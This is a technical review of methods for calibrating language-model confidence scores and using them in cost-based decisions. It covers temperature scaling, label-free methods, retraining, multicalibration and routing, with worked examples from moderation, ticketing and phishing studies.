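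Letting a model reason step by step also worsened calibration, because a model often can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it. Pretrained models became underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 attempts was well below 1. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. A temperature fitted on either set of problems would therefore worsen calibration on the other.

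Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest that pretrained language models avoided the overconfidence of Guo and colleagues' image classifiers because developers watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data, so it would allow miscalibration on questions about common misconceptions, for example. Sampling 50 answers per case would also be too expensive for many programs.

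### Six language models as content moderators

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured calibration before and after temperature scaling on the decision whether to flag content as unsafe, which companies increasingly automate. Hu took 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven existing benchmarks. These cover harmful replies, attempts to trick a chatbot, harmless requests that sound dangerous, immoral actions, offensive dialogue and hateful statements about groups. All models received the same prompt, in which option A was to flag the item and option B was not to flag it.

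The six general-purpose models each gave an answer and a confidence from 1 to 10, which Hu rescaled to between 0 and 1. Hu also read the token probabilities of A and B. To correct these, Hu pooled the seven benchmarks, fitted a temperature for each model on a random half of the items, and measured ECE on the other half. Hu repeated this with 20 random splits.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | ECE of stated confidence |
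|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 |

These temperatures are very high. With T = 8.1, a reported probability of 0.999 becomes 0.70. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six models, a corrected probability of 0.9 corresponds to a reported one above 0.999997, so a program that receives probabilities rounded to three or four decimals can't apply the correction properly. Before correction, all six models had an NLL between 0.73 and 2.44, worse than the 0.693 they would get by always reporting 0.5, even though Qwen2.5-32B was right 86% of the time.

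The aggregate figures hide large differences in the kinds of mistakes the models made. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. The low figure for harmful items is misleading, because any model that confidently flags nearly everything will appear well calibrated on items that should all be flagged. For a new post, a program has only the model's answer, not the true label. On this balanced set, Llama was right about 52% of the time when it answered "flag" and about 66% of the time when it answered "do not flag". A single temperature can't correct the two answers separately, which may partly explain the remaining ECE of 0.118.

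Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six models before temperature scaling, but afterward token probabilities were better calibrated for every model except OLMo-2-7B. Token probabilities were also better at ranking mistakes for all six. They are therefore usually the better choice when a program can read them and has labels to fit T. Hu recommends stated confidence when token probabilities are unavailable.

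Two models with similar calibration can differ in usefulness. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B both started with an ECE of 0.125. If a person reviewed the half of the items with the lowest confidence, Qwen's error rate on the rest would fall from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo's would fall only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

Hu also tested four models built for moderation. Their average ECE ranged from 0.076 to 0.178, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models on the same benchmarks. The moderation models also raised fewer false alarms, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful content.

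Small changes to the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. When Hu replaced the option letters with "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions to flagging 73% of the acceptable ones. A temperature fitted with one order of the options is unreliable with the other.

The test used only English text and about 200 items per benchmark. Real platforms usually have a much smaller share of harmful content than the test did. The six models are small, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, and came out well before the frontier models of 2026.

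### What is known about frontier models

Hu tried to include newer OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini returned token probabilities, and their ECE was 0.146, slightly higher than Qwen2.5-32B's. GPT-5.4-mini reasons before it answers, and its interface hides token probabilities, so only its stated confidence was available.

GPT-5.5 provides token probabilities if the user turns reasoning off. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) used this setting to test how well the model judges social-science research. GPT-5.5's average ECE was 0.626, compared with 0.701 for GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.5 was overconfident throughout, it can't have been right more than about 37% of the time, so its high ECE also reflects a hard task. Smaller models that the researchers had trained on the task had much lower ECEs, such as 0.096 for GPT-4.1-nano in management research. With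 reasoning on, the frontier models returned only answers, so the study could not measure their calibration this way.

For these models, researchers often have to rely on stated confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured its calibration on tasks that required filling gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an ECE of 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, the best results among the models tested. Their errors differed more at the highest level of confidence, which is most relevant to a strict threshold, with 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. The paper suggests that the developers of these three models trained them to match confidence to correctness, but this is an inference from the results.

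GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which asked models from six companies to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. It put almost all its answers in the top band, from 90 to 100. In one condition, the 123 answers in this band had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. When the evidence was harder to find, 118 answers had an average confidence of 98.4%, and 81.4% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more bands.

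A temperature of about 2.65 would turn 0.985 into 0.829. It would also work reasonably well in the harder condition, turning 0.984 into 0.826. But nearly all the answers would have about the same probability, so a program with a threshold of 0.9 would send almost everything to a reviewer, and one with a threshold of 0.75 would accept almost everything, unless the differences between, say, 95 and 100 are informative.

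ECE doesn't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports the average of confidence minus correctness, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The benchmark is for models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average for GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 answers would be +0.156, which indicates overconfidence. A negative value would indicate underconfidence, which occurs in some typed decision models.

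### Fitting a temperature without labels

If post-training spoils the calibration of a well-calibrated model, the pretrained version can help repair it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this, called DACA, in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. DACA runs both versions on the same unlabelled questions and chooses the T for the post-trained model that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities and the pretrained model's.

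DACA ignores questions on which the two models choose different answers. Suppose the pretrained model puts 0.7 on "no" and 0.3 on "yes", and the post-trained model answers "yes". No positive temperature can reverse the post-trained model's answer, so the closest match to the pretrained model's probabilities is 0.5 for each answer, which requires an infinite T. Including many such questions would make the fitted T too high. The pretrained model's 0.3 is also probably too low an estimate of the chance that "yes" is right, because post-training usually improves accuracy.

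On MMLU, DACA lowered the ECE of the post-trained Gemma-3-12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Temperature scaling with labels lowered it slightly less, to 0.098. Both methods fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects, which left temperature scaling with fewer labels for each fit and may have put it at a disadvantage. DACA also works when a model's own pretrained version is not public. With the pretrained Gemma-3-12B as the reference, it reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

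The models often disagree, so DACA discards a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a median disagreement rate of 29% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 47% on MathQA, a set of math word problems. Adding back roughly half of the discarded questions improved calibration, but adding back all of them undid much of the benefit. SupportCal keeps them all and weights each one.

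The weight depends on how much probability the pretrained models give the post-trained model's answer, relative to their most probable option. If the post-trained model's own pretrained version gives that answer 0.3 and its most probable option 0.5, the ratio is 0.6. SupportCal calculates the same ratio for several other pretrained models of similar size and averages the results. If the average is 0.8, the question gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Questions on which all the models have the same most probable option get a weight of 1.

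| Average ECE | Uncorrected | Stated confidence | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 models | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| MathQA, 7 models | 0.264 | 0.522 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from using any reasonable temperature, and SupportCal's weights add one or two percentage points. The experiments compare SupportCal only with other methods that need no labels, so they don't show whether it outperforms ordinary temperature scaling. Stated confidence was less well calibrated than the uncorrected token probabilities on these questions, by a wide margin on mathematics, so Hu's result for stated confidence doesn't hold everywhere.

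Without labels, an operator also can't tell when the method has failed. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, SupportCal left an average ECE of 0.151, barely below DACA's 0.166. On the medical questions, SupportCal's ECE for one large model, Yi-1.5-34B, was 0.103, while simply averaging the model's probabilities over different orders of the options gave 0.046.

### Calibrating during training

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, address the problem that Desai and Durrett encountered when they reused a temperature on a new kind of data. Their method, CALM, trains the model further to improve the calibration of its probabilities across tasks. It uses bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The inner problem is to find model weights that predict the training answers well under a modified loss, which gives each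 token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and constant. The outer problem is to choose these multipliers and constants so that the resulting model's predictions on separate questions are as spread out as possible.

Spreading out the predictions counteracts overconfidence and needs no labels for the separate questions. On its own, it would eventually make every option equally probable, so the inner problem has to limit it. Solving the inner problem completely after every change would take far too much compute for a large model, so CALM takes a few training steps and uses the result as an approximation.

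Jin and colleagues tested four models that had already gone through preference training. In the first test, they trained on general questions and instructions and measured ECE on multiple-choice exam questions. In the second, they used exam questions for both training and measurement.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature, new kind of question | CALM, new kind of question | Temperature, same kind | CALM, same kind |
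|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

When the test questions were of a different kind from the calibration questions, CALM had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for three of the four models. For two of them, using the temperature fitted to the calibration questions was worse than no correction. When the calibration and test questions matched, temperature scaling had the lower ECE for all four models, and for the Llama model its ECE was one-eighth of CALM's. A company that can label cases from its own task therefore has little reason to retrain the model with CALM. The method is more relevant to developers whose models have to handle many tasks without labeled cases.

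Unlike temperature scaling, retraining can also change the answers. On the new kind of question, CALM reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6% and the Llama model's from 66.8% to 64.5%. The ECE of these two models also varied considerably across training runs with different random seeds, so their large improvements in the table are less certain than the smaller ones for Vicuna and OLMo.

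## Does calibrating first improve the decisions?

Calibrating first can cut costs considerably, but sometimes it changes no decisions, and few studies have tested whether it helps. If the thresholds come from costs, replacing every reported probability with the true rate never makes decisions worse on average. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) models when language-model agents should hand a task to a person, and proves that the expected cost in this model rises with the size of the miscalibration. But a fitted temperature only approximates the true rates, so experiments are needed to measure how much it helps in practice.

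### Costs on short requests

Brom and Weigang measured these costs for Jev and several versions of Laya. They took 2,000 short requests to a digital assistant, each in both Portuguese and English, and asked the models what the user wanted. The models chose from five options, the right one and four drawn at random from the other requests. Brom and Weigang fitted the temperatures on half of the requests in each language and calculated the costs on the other half.

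As with the ordinary and expensive parcels, a review cost 1 unit and a wrong action cost 10 or 100, so the thresholds were 0.9 and 0.99. Reviewing everything would have cost 1.00 per request.

| Model | Fitted T | Cost of a wrong action | Cost per request, uncorrected | Cost per request, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya multilingual, in Portuguese | 1.77 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Laya multilingual, in Portuguese | 1.77 | 100 | 3.04 | 1.28 |
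| Laya English, in English | 0.75 | 100 | 0.83 | 1.01 |

The multilingual version of Laya was overconfident and right only 73% of the time. With its uncorrected probabilities and a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the program did barely better than reviewing everything. Temperature scaling cut the cost by 20% and lowered the ECE from 0.110 to 0.045.

At 100 to 1, the correction cut the cost by 58%. Before the correction, the total for 1,000 cases was 3,040 units. Reviews can account for at most 1,000 of those units, so the program took at least 21 wrong actions. After the correction, the total was 1,280 units, so it took at most 12. But reviewing every case would have cost only 1,000 units. With a calibrated model, the total should exceed that only by chance, because the program acts only when the expected cost of acting is lower than the cost of a review. The corrected probabilities near 0.99 were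 probably still too high.

The English version of Laya was underconfident. Its fitted temperature of 0.75 made the probabilities more extreme, so the program acted more often. It took five wrong actions instead of one, while reviews, judging by the totals, fell from 730 to 510. Fewer reviews reduced the total loss by 220 units, but the extra mistakes added 400. With three wrong actions instead of five, the correction would have lowered the total loss slightly, so Brom and Weigang call this result suggestive rather than established. The ECE improved from 0.059 to 0.047, but a single temperature can improve the ECE and still leave the highest probabilities wrong.

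In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), isotonic regression raised high confidences to exactly 1.0, including some for wrong decisions about security incidents. In one case, the model rated an incident's severity as 3 when the reference answer was 4. Its calibrated confidence was 1.0, so no threshold below 1 would have sent the case to a person. The paper gives this as a practical reason to prefer temperature scaling.

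Brom and Weigang used Jev's probabilities as returned. Jev rounds them to two decimals, and about three-quarters of its answers have a probability of 1.00, which temperature scaling cannot change. Even so, its cost in Portuguese at 10 to 1 was 0.248 per request, less than a third of the corrected multilingual Laya's. Jev was right 95% of the time and had an ECE of 0.020. Choosing a more accurate model therefore lowered the cost much more than calibrating the weaker one.

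Jev's errors were also concentrated among its least confident answers. Sending the least confident 10% of the Portuguese requests to a person removed 32 of its 53 errors, at about three reviews per error. The next 10% required about six reviews per error, which is still worthwhile if a wrong action is as bad as ten reviews. Beyond that, almost no errors were left to remove.

A threshold computed from costs did about as well for Jev as one tuned on labelled data. The threshold with the lowest cost on the 1,000 calibration requests had a cost of 0.234 per request on the remaining requests, compared with 0.248 for the computed threshold of 0.9. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, tuning did worse for a version of Laya that Brom and Weigang had trained further on Portuguese requests, with a cost of 0.90 compared with 0.59 for the computed threshold.

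Tuning for a measure that ignores the costs did worse too. Brom and Weigang chose the cutoff with the highest F1 score, which penalises wrong actions and needless reviews about equally. With this cutoff, the program acted on 97.2% of Jev's Portuguese answers, 39 of them wrong, and reviewed the other 28. If a review costs 1 and a wrong action costs 10, the average cost is 0.418 per request. Brom and Weigang warn against choosing the temperature to maximise F1 or minimise cost, because this would distort the probabilities that the threshold formula needs.

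### When the top answer beats the probabilities

A very accurate model can still lead to poor decisions if it is underconfident. In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) had six typed decision models rate the priority of 500 support tickets from 0 to 4. Under the rule stated in the question, a ticket starts with 0 to 2 points for urgency, gains a point if the customer is angry and another if the customer has a gold or enterprise account, and can't exceed 4. The researchers generated the tickets from templates, so they could compute the right priority for each.

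Setting a ticket's priority too low cost 2 units per level, and setting it too high cost 1. The researchers compared taking each model's top answer with choosing the level that had the lowest expected cost under that model's probabilities. The table gives the cost per 10,000 tickets. Accuracy is the median over several wordings of the question. Kev is a family of open-weight models.

| Model | Accuracy | Fitted T | Cost of the top answer | Cost of choosing by expected cost |
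|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.874 | 0.66 | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 0.565 | 0.78 | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev, 4 billion | 0.446 | 0.50 | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Laya typed-decisions | 0.383 | 0.97 | 11,924 | 10,802 |
| Laya English | 0.343 | 5.04 | 12,740 | 11,840 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 0.282 | 0.67 | 13,580 | 9,860 |

Choosing by expected cost more than doubled the cost for Jev, the most accurate model, and raised it by two-thirds for the next most accurate. It lowered the cost for the four weaker models, although the reductions for the two Laya models could be due to chance. Many of the tickets share a template, so the results are less certain than they would be with 500 independent tickets.

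For example, suppose that raising a ticket's priority by one level reduces the loss by 2 units if the true priority is higher and increases it by 1 unit if it isn't. The program should then raise the priority when the probability of a higher one is above 1/3. If an underconfident model puts 0.04 on level 1, 0.60 on level 2 and 0.36 on level 3, the program chooses level 3, even though the model's top answer is level 2. Dividing the logits by 0.66, the temperature that Sharma and colleagues fitted for Jev, changes the probabilities to 0.01, 0.68 and 0.31, so the program chooses level 2.

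Underconfidence puts too much probability on levels other than the top answer. If setting the priority too high were as bad as setting it too low, the excess above and below the top answer would often cancel. Because the program treats setting it too low as worse, it gives more weight to the levels above and raises the priority of tickets that were already right. Most of the tickets it moved for Jev had already been right. Jev's mistakes also happened to be overestimates of the urgency of some routine requests, which raising the priority couldn't correct.

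Sharma and colleagues ran the cost test only on the raw probabilities. Their results show that acting on miscalibrated probabilities can be worse than ignoring them, but not how much of Jev's loss temperature scaling would have removed. In the table, the fitted temperature also doesn't predict which models do worse when choosing by expected cost. The 4-billion-parameter Kev was more underconfident than Jev, with a T of 0.50, but choosing by expected cost nearly halved its costs. Its top answers were wrong more than half the time, so there was much more to gain from choosing other answers.

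The effect depends on the question as well as the model. The smallest Kev was the least accurate at setting priorities, but almost always right about whether a customer was angry. Missing an angry customer cost 3 units and a false alarm cost 0.5, so the program should mark a customer as angry when the probability is above 1/7. Applying this threshold to the smallest Kev's raw probabilities raised the cost from 70 to 3,560 per 10,000 tickets, the same as marking every customer as angry.

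Underconfidence does more harm when the costs of different errors are further apart. When setting a priority too low cost 20 times as much per level as setting it too high, choosing the priority with the lowest expected cost under Jev's probabilities led to 6.5 times the cost of taking Jev's top answer.

Applying the threshold also produced worse decisions than following Jev's top answer when Jev checked 500 emails for phishing. A missed attack counted as a loss of 20 units and a false alarm as a loss of 1, so the threshold for flagging an email was 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev's top answer was right about 98% of the time, and following it led to a total loss of 160 units. But Jev gave nearly every legitimate email a probability of phishing above 4.8%, so applying the threshold flagged 498 of the 500 emails, and the false alarms added up to a loss of 241 units.

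The best temperature for this question was 0.21. With that correction, an email would need a reported probability of about 0.35 to reach the 4.8% threshold, so the program would flag far fewer emails. It could still miss the eight attacks that the top answer missed, if their reported probabilities were below 0.35. Sharma and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 3,000 new emails and found a similar loss, but that loss came from a single email template, so it may not carry over to real mail.

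### Lower ECE, same decisions

In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a controller for an assistant that follows what a user does on a computer and offers help. The controller is a small model that works on a graph of recent events, files and applications. When the controller's estimated probability that help is needed is at least 0.5, a language model writes a suggestion.

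The controller was overconfident, with a fitted temperature of about 3.27. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.336 to 0.227 and its Brier score from 0.310 to 0.259, but it didn't change any decisions, because the threshold was 0.5 and temperature scaling doesn't move a binary probability across 0.5.

The correction could have changed the assistant's decisions at another threshold. If the assistant needed a probability of 0.6 to interrupt, the corrected controller would stay silent whenever the original probability was between 0.60 and 0.79. At a threshold of 0.8, it would stay silent for every original probability up to 0.989. When Liu and colleagues varied the threshold on the uncorrected probabilities, the quality of the assistant's suggestions changed little between 0.4 and 0.6. They did not quantify how bad an interruption is relative to a missed opportunity, so we can't tell from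 the study which threshold would have been best.

The corrected ECE and Brier score are also both worse than those of a controller that always reports 0.5. That controller would have an ECE of about 0.16, because about 34% of the test events called for help, and a Brier score of 0.25. The temperature was fitted on a set of events of which 55% called for help, and 88% of the labels used to train the controller did. A temperature above 1 can pull a probability of 0.9 toward 0.5 but not below it, so it can't correct a model that overestimates how often help is needed.

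Temperature scaling also did not change the false alarms or misses of the six content moderators that Hu tested. A moderation system benefits from temperature scaling only if it uses a threshold other than 0.5 or passes the probability to another component.

Calibration can also affect which cases people review first. Suppose a moderation team can check only a fixed number of posts a day and chooses those with reported probabilities closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), this rule reduced losses more than checking the posts that people were likely to disagree about, but partly by luck. Isotonic regression showed that a reported probability of 0.5 corresponded to a true rate of only 0.24, which happened to be near the decision threshold in that test. If errors were weighted differently, the threshold would move, and the same rule could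 pick the wrong posts.

With calibrated probabilities, the team can instead compare posts by the expected loss from the best automatic decision, which is the smaller of M × p and F × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the post is harmful, M is the loss from missing a harmful post and F is the loss from removing a harmless one. If M is 3 and F is 1, the expected loss is 0.72 for a post with p = 0.24 and 0.5 for a post with p = 0.5. The team should check the first post before the second, even though the model is more certain about the first.

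### Sending queries to a larger model

Many companies save money by answering easy queries with a small language model and sending hard ones to a larger model. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, tested this approach on 75,000 photo searches from a company's image library. The models had to extract details such as the camera, lens and shutter speed. The small model, with 4 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.847, and the large one, with 12 billion, scored 0.932. Kotte measured cost by the time taken per query, which was 3.02 times as long for the large model.

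The method has three steps:

1. For each token the small model generates, take the difference between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens. Average these differences and subtract the result from 1 to get an uncertainty score.
2. Use isotonic regression on 22,500 labelled queries to convert this score into the probability that the answer contains a mistake.
3. On another 15,000 queries, find the cheapest threshold that keeps the F1 score of the combined system at 0.91.

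On the remaining 37,500 queries, the system cost 2.08 times as much per query as the small model alone. Using only the large model would have cost 3.02 times as much as the small model, so the system saved 31% (95% confidence interval 27% to 35%). Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.08.

Most of this saving doesn't depend on calibration. Without any calibration, a cutoff on the entropy of the small model's token probabilities cost 2.31, a saving of 24%. The further saving may come from a better uncertainty score. Isotonic regression keeps the queries in the same order, apart from ties, so a cutoff on the uncorrected score could send almost the same queries to the large model. Kotte compared calibrated and uncalibrated versions of the score by ECE but did not report what each would cost. Calibration would be more useful to a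 company that computes its threshold from costs and doesn't have 15,000 labelled queries on which to search for one.

The 31% saving is also probably too high for a system that runs the models one after the other. Kotte's cost formula counts only the large model for a forwarded query, even though the small model must answer first to produce the uncertainty score. The reported costs imply that the system forwarded about 53% of the queries. Counting both models for these queries raises the average cost to about 2.61 and lowers the saving to 13%. By the same calculation, the entropy cutoff would save about 2%.

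Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they sent Laya's uncertain answers to Jev. In the phishing test, they forwarded every answer with an uncorrected confidence below 0.7, about a third of the total. Accuracy rose from 71% to 86%, compared with 80% when they forwarded the same number at random. But each email came with eight questions, at least one of which always got an uncertain answer, so the program had to call Jev for every email. A call with one question costs 41% as much as a call with all eight, so the saving was much smaller than the share of forwarded answers suggests.

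Calibration may let a program handle more cases itself, but setting a separate cutoff for each group of answers can sometimes do the same. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) divided Laya's answers into groups and aimed to have the program answer as many questions as possible with an error rate of about 10%. With the original confidences and a single cutoff, it answered 6.9% of the questions. Fitting a temperature to each group raised this to 46.3%, with 10.5% of those answers wrong. Keeping the original confidences and choosing a cutoff for each group gave 45.4%, so Khan and Misri attribute most of the gain to treating the groups separately.

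## When is one temperature not enough?

Temperature scaling works if a model's logits are too large or too small by the same factor everywhere. If the error has some other form, the fitted temperature is a compromise that may leave the program's decisions as bad as before or make them worse.

### A constant offset

Suppose a model is biased toward "yes", so that every logit is 1.5 too high. When it gives a probability of 0.5, its logit is 0 but the correct logit is −1.5, and the true rate is about 0.18. No temperature can correct this answer, because dividing a logit of 0 by any temperature still gives 0.

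With the same offset, a reported probability of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of 0.67, and a reported 0.1 to a true 0.02. The model is therefore overconfident in its "yes" answers, which need a temperature above 1, and underconfident in its "no" answers, which need one below 1.

Suppose a model gives 100 cases a "yes" probability of 0.9, and 67 of them are "yes". It gives another 100 cases a probability of 0.1, and 2 of them are "yes". The best temperature is 1.42, which changes the probabilities to 0.825 and 0.175. The model's confidence is now 0.825 for all 200 answers, and 165 of them (82.5%) are right, so the ECE of its confidence is zero.

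The program still makes wrong decisions on both kinds of order. On cheap orders, with a threshold of 0.75, it acts on every answer, but acting on a "yes" has an expected cost of 1.32 units, more than the 1 unit a review costs. On ordinary orders, with a threshold of 0.9, it sends every answer to a reviewer, although the "no" answers are right 98% of the time and acting on one has an expected cost of only 0.2 units.

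Platt scaling can correct the error because it adds an intercept. Fitted to these 200 cases, it gives a slope of 1.05 and an intercept of −1.59, close to the true values of 1 and −1.5. The program has to fit it to the probability of "yes", not to the model's confidence in its chosen answer. All 200 answers have the same confidence, so fitting to that would again give 0.825 for every case. With more than two options, each option needs its own constant, as in vector scaling or Dirichlet calibration.

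Unlike a temperature, the intercept changes some of the answers. Every reported probability between 0.5 and 0.82 becomes a "no", which is correct here because the true rate is below one half. A model like Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the benign items in Hu's moderation tests, needs this kind of correction.

An offset can also appear in a model that was perfectly calibrated, if the share of "yes" cases changes. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "yes" are the overall odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence in the case. If the share of "yes" cases goes from π to π′, and the cases within each class look the same as before, only the overall odds change. The correct logit is then

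new logit = old logit + ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

Going from 50% to 18% gives the offset of 1.5 in the example. If a content-moderation model is calibrated on posts of which half are harmful and then used on a platform where 2% are, the offset is 3.9, and a post with a reported probability of 0.9 has about a 16% chance of being harmful. The operator can calculate this correction from the two shares without new labelled scores, but has to know the new share.

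Liu and colleagues' controller for a computer assistant may have had this problem. In training, 88% of events called for help, compared with 34% in testing. If nothing else had changed, the controller's logits would have been 2.7 too high, and when it reported a probability of 50%, the true probability would have been about 7%.

### Groups whose errors cancel

Khan and Misri found that a single temperature made Laya's calibration worse. They tested the released English model on 1,065 synthetic questions, mostly about support messages, with labels written by another language model. They grouped the questions by type and number of options. The two largest groups both asked the model to choose from a list:

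| Options in the list | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 681 | 68.7% | 0.633 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 270 | 72.2% | 0.947 | 4.20 |

Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on the long lists and underconfident by 0.05 on the short ones. Across all questions, its average confidence was only 0.027 above its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.073, which looks acceptable. But the average of the ECEs for the separate groups was 0.143.

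| Correction | ECE of all questions together | Average ECE over the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.143 |
| One temperature | 0.173 | 0.210 |
| One temperature per group | 0.039 | 0.073 |

The single temperature, 2.43, was too low for the long lists, and on the short lists it made an underconfident model even less confident. The NLL of the confidences still fell, from 0.694 to 0.660, probably because the confident mistakes on the long lists had contributed so much to it. An operator who checked only the NLL would have concluded that the correction worked.

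Using a separate temperature for each group reduced the share of wrong answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a program using Laya's original confidences would answer 34% of the questions and get 16% of those wrong. With the group temperatures, it would answer 29% and get 5.8% of those wrong. For example, Laya filed a customer's complaint about rate-limiting errors under "latency" with a confidence of 0.999, when the right topic was "API". The correction lowered the confidence to 0.79, so the program would send the message to a person.

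The best temperature for the long lists is uncertain because Laya's saved probabilities had only four decimals, and nearly all of these questions had at least one option at exactly zero. The best temperature ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on the number that replaced the zeros, but the improvement in ECE was about the same throughout.

Developers of other typed decision models also fit separate temperatures. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reads the probabilities of answer letters from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, without training it further. The best temperature was 6.0 for choosing from a list and 7.2 for yes/no questions. A shared temperature would have done little harm, since a yes/no answer at 0.99 becomes 0.68 at a temperature of 6.0 and 0.65 at 7.2. Separate temperatures matter far more for Laya, where one group needs sharpening and the other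 softening.

A group can contain errors in opposite directions. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Rastogi and Saravia (2026) fit one temperature for the whole model and then adjust it for each question type. They point out that the adjustment can't help if the model is overconfident on one source of questions and underconfident on another source of the same type. For example, Laya's average confidence on short lists was 0.22 too low for the Japanese messages and 0.15 too high for the Arabic ones, but both got the same temperature.

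### Multicalibration

It is tempting to keep splitting the cases into smaller groups, but a case can belong to several groups at once. An order might be expensive, written in Japanese and missing a photo, and each of these groups might need a different temperature. Multicalibration asks for a single set of probabilities that is calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap:

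P(answer is right | confidence = s and the case is in group G) = s, for every s and every G on the list

Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that much of the interest in it came from research on fairness, where the groups are groups of people. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. List the groups that might matter.
2. Within each group, compare the reported probabilities with the observed frequencies at each level of probability.
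3. Where the gap exceeds some tolerance and there are enough cases, shift the probabilities of those cases by the gap.
4. Repeat until no large gaps remain.

The loop has to end because each shift lowers the Brier score on the calibration set, and that score can't fall below zero. Shifting a share m of the cases by a gap g lowers the score by m × g².

Suppose the model reports 0.92 for 400 ordinary orders and is right on 368 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated on these orders. But 200 of the orders came with photos, and the model is right on 98% of those, compared with 86% of the orders without photos. The program acts on all 400 orders, at an expected cost of 1.4 units for each one without a photo. Multicalibration would lower the probability for the orders without photos to 0.86, and the program would then send them for review, at a cost of 1 unit each.

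Multicalibration can only correct differences between groups that the operator lists and has enough labels to check. If the decision threshold varies by instance, these should include groups based on cost, so that errors on cheap orders can't cancel out errors on expensive ones.

### Temperatures that depend on the input

A developer can train a small model to predict the right temperature from the input instead of defining groups. A method called Thermometer learns from labelled data for many tasks, then predicts a temperature for a new task from unlabelled examples. Adaptive temperature scaling predicts a separate temperature for each token from the language model's internal activations. Both rely on patterns from the training tasks also holding for new ones.

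These methods can't remove an offset either, but they can change the order of yes/no cases, which a single temperature can't do. If the program softens the probabilities for one kind of question and sharpens them for another, some answers move above others in the ranking.

The temperatures that Khan and Misri fitted to Laya's groups improved the ranking of answers by confidence, as measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute AURC, we accept a model's answers one at a time, starting with the most confident, record the error rate among the accepted answers after each step, and then average these rates. Lower is better. The group temperatures lowered AURC from 0.182 to 0.137, although the order within each group hardly changed.

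### Data unlike the calibration set

A temperature fitted on one kind of data can be wrong for another, as Desai and Durrett found when they moved from Quora questions to tweets. Users of open-weight decision models often have this problem, because the developers fit a temperature on their own data and release it with the model.

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) measures the effect for two sizes of Kev. The smaller model ships with a temperature of 2.35 and the larger with 2.30. The table gives the ECE with these temperatures and with a temperature of 1.

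| Task | Options | Kev 0.8B, T = 1 | Kev 0.8B, as shipped | Kev 9B, T = 1 | Kev 9B, as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflows | 2 to 5 | 0.161 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
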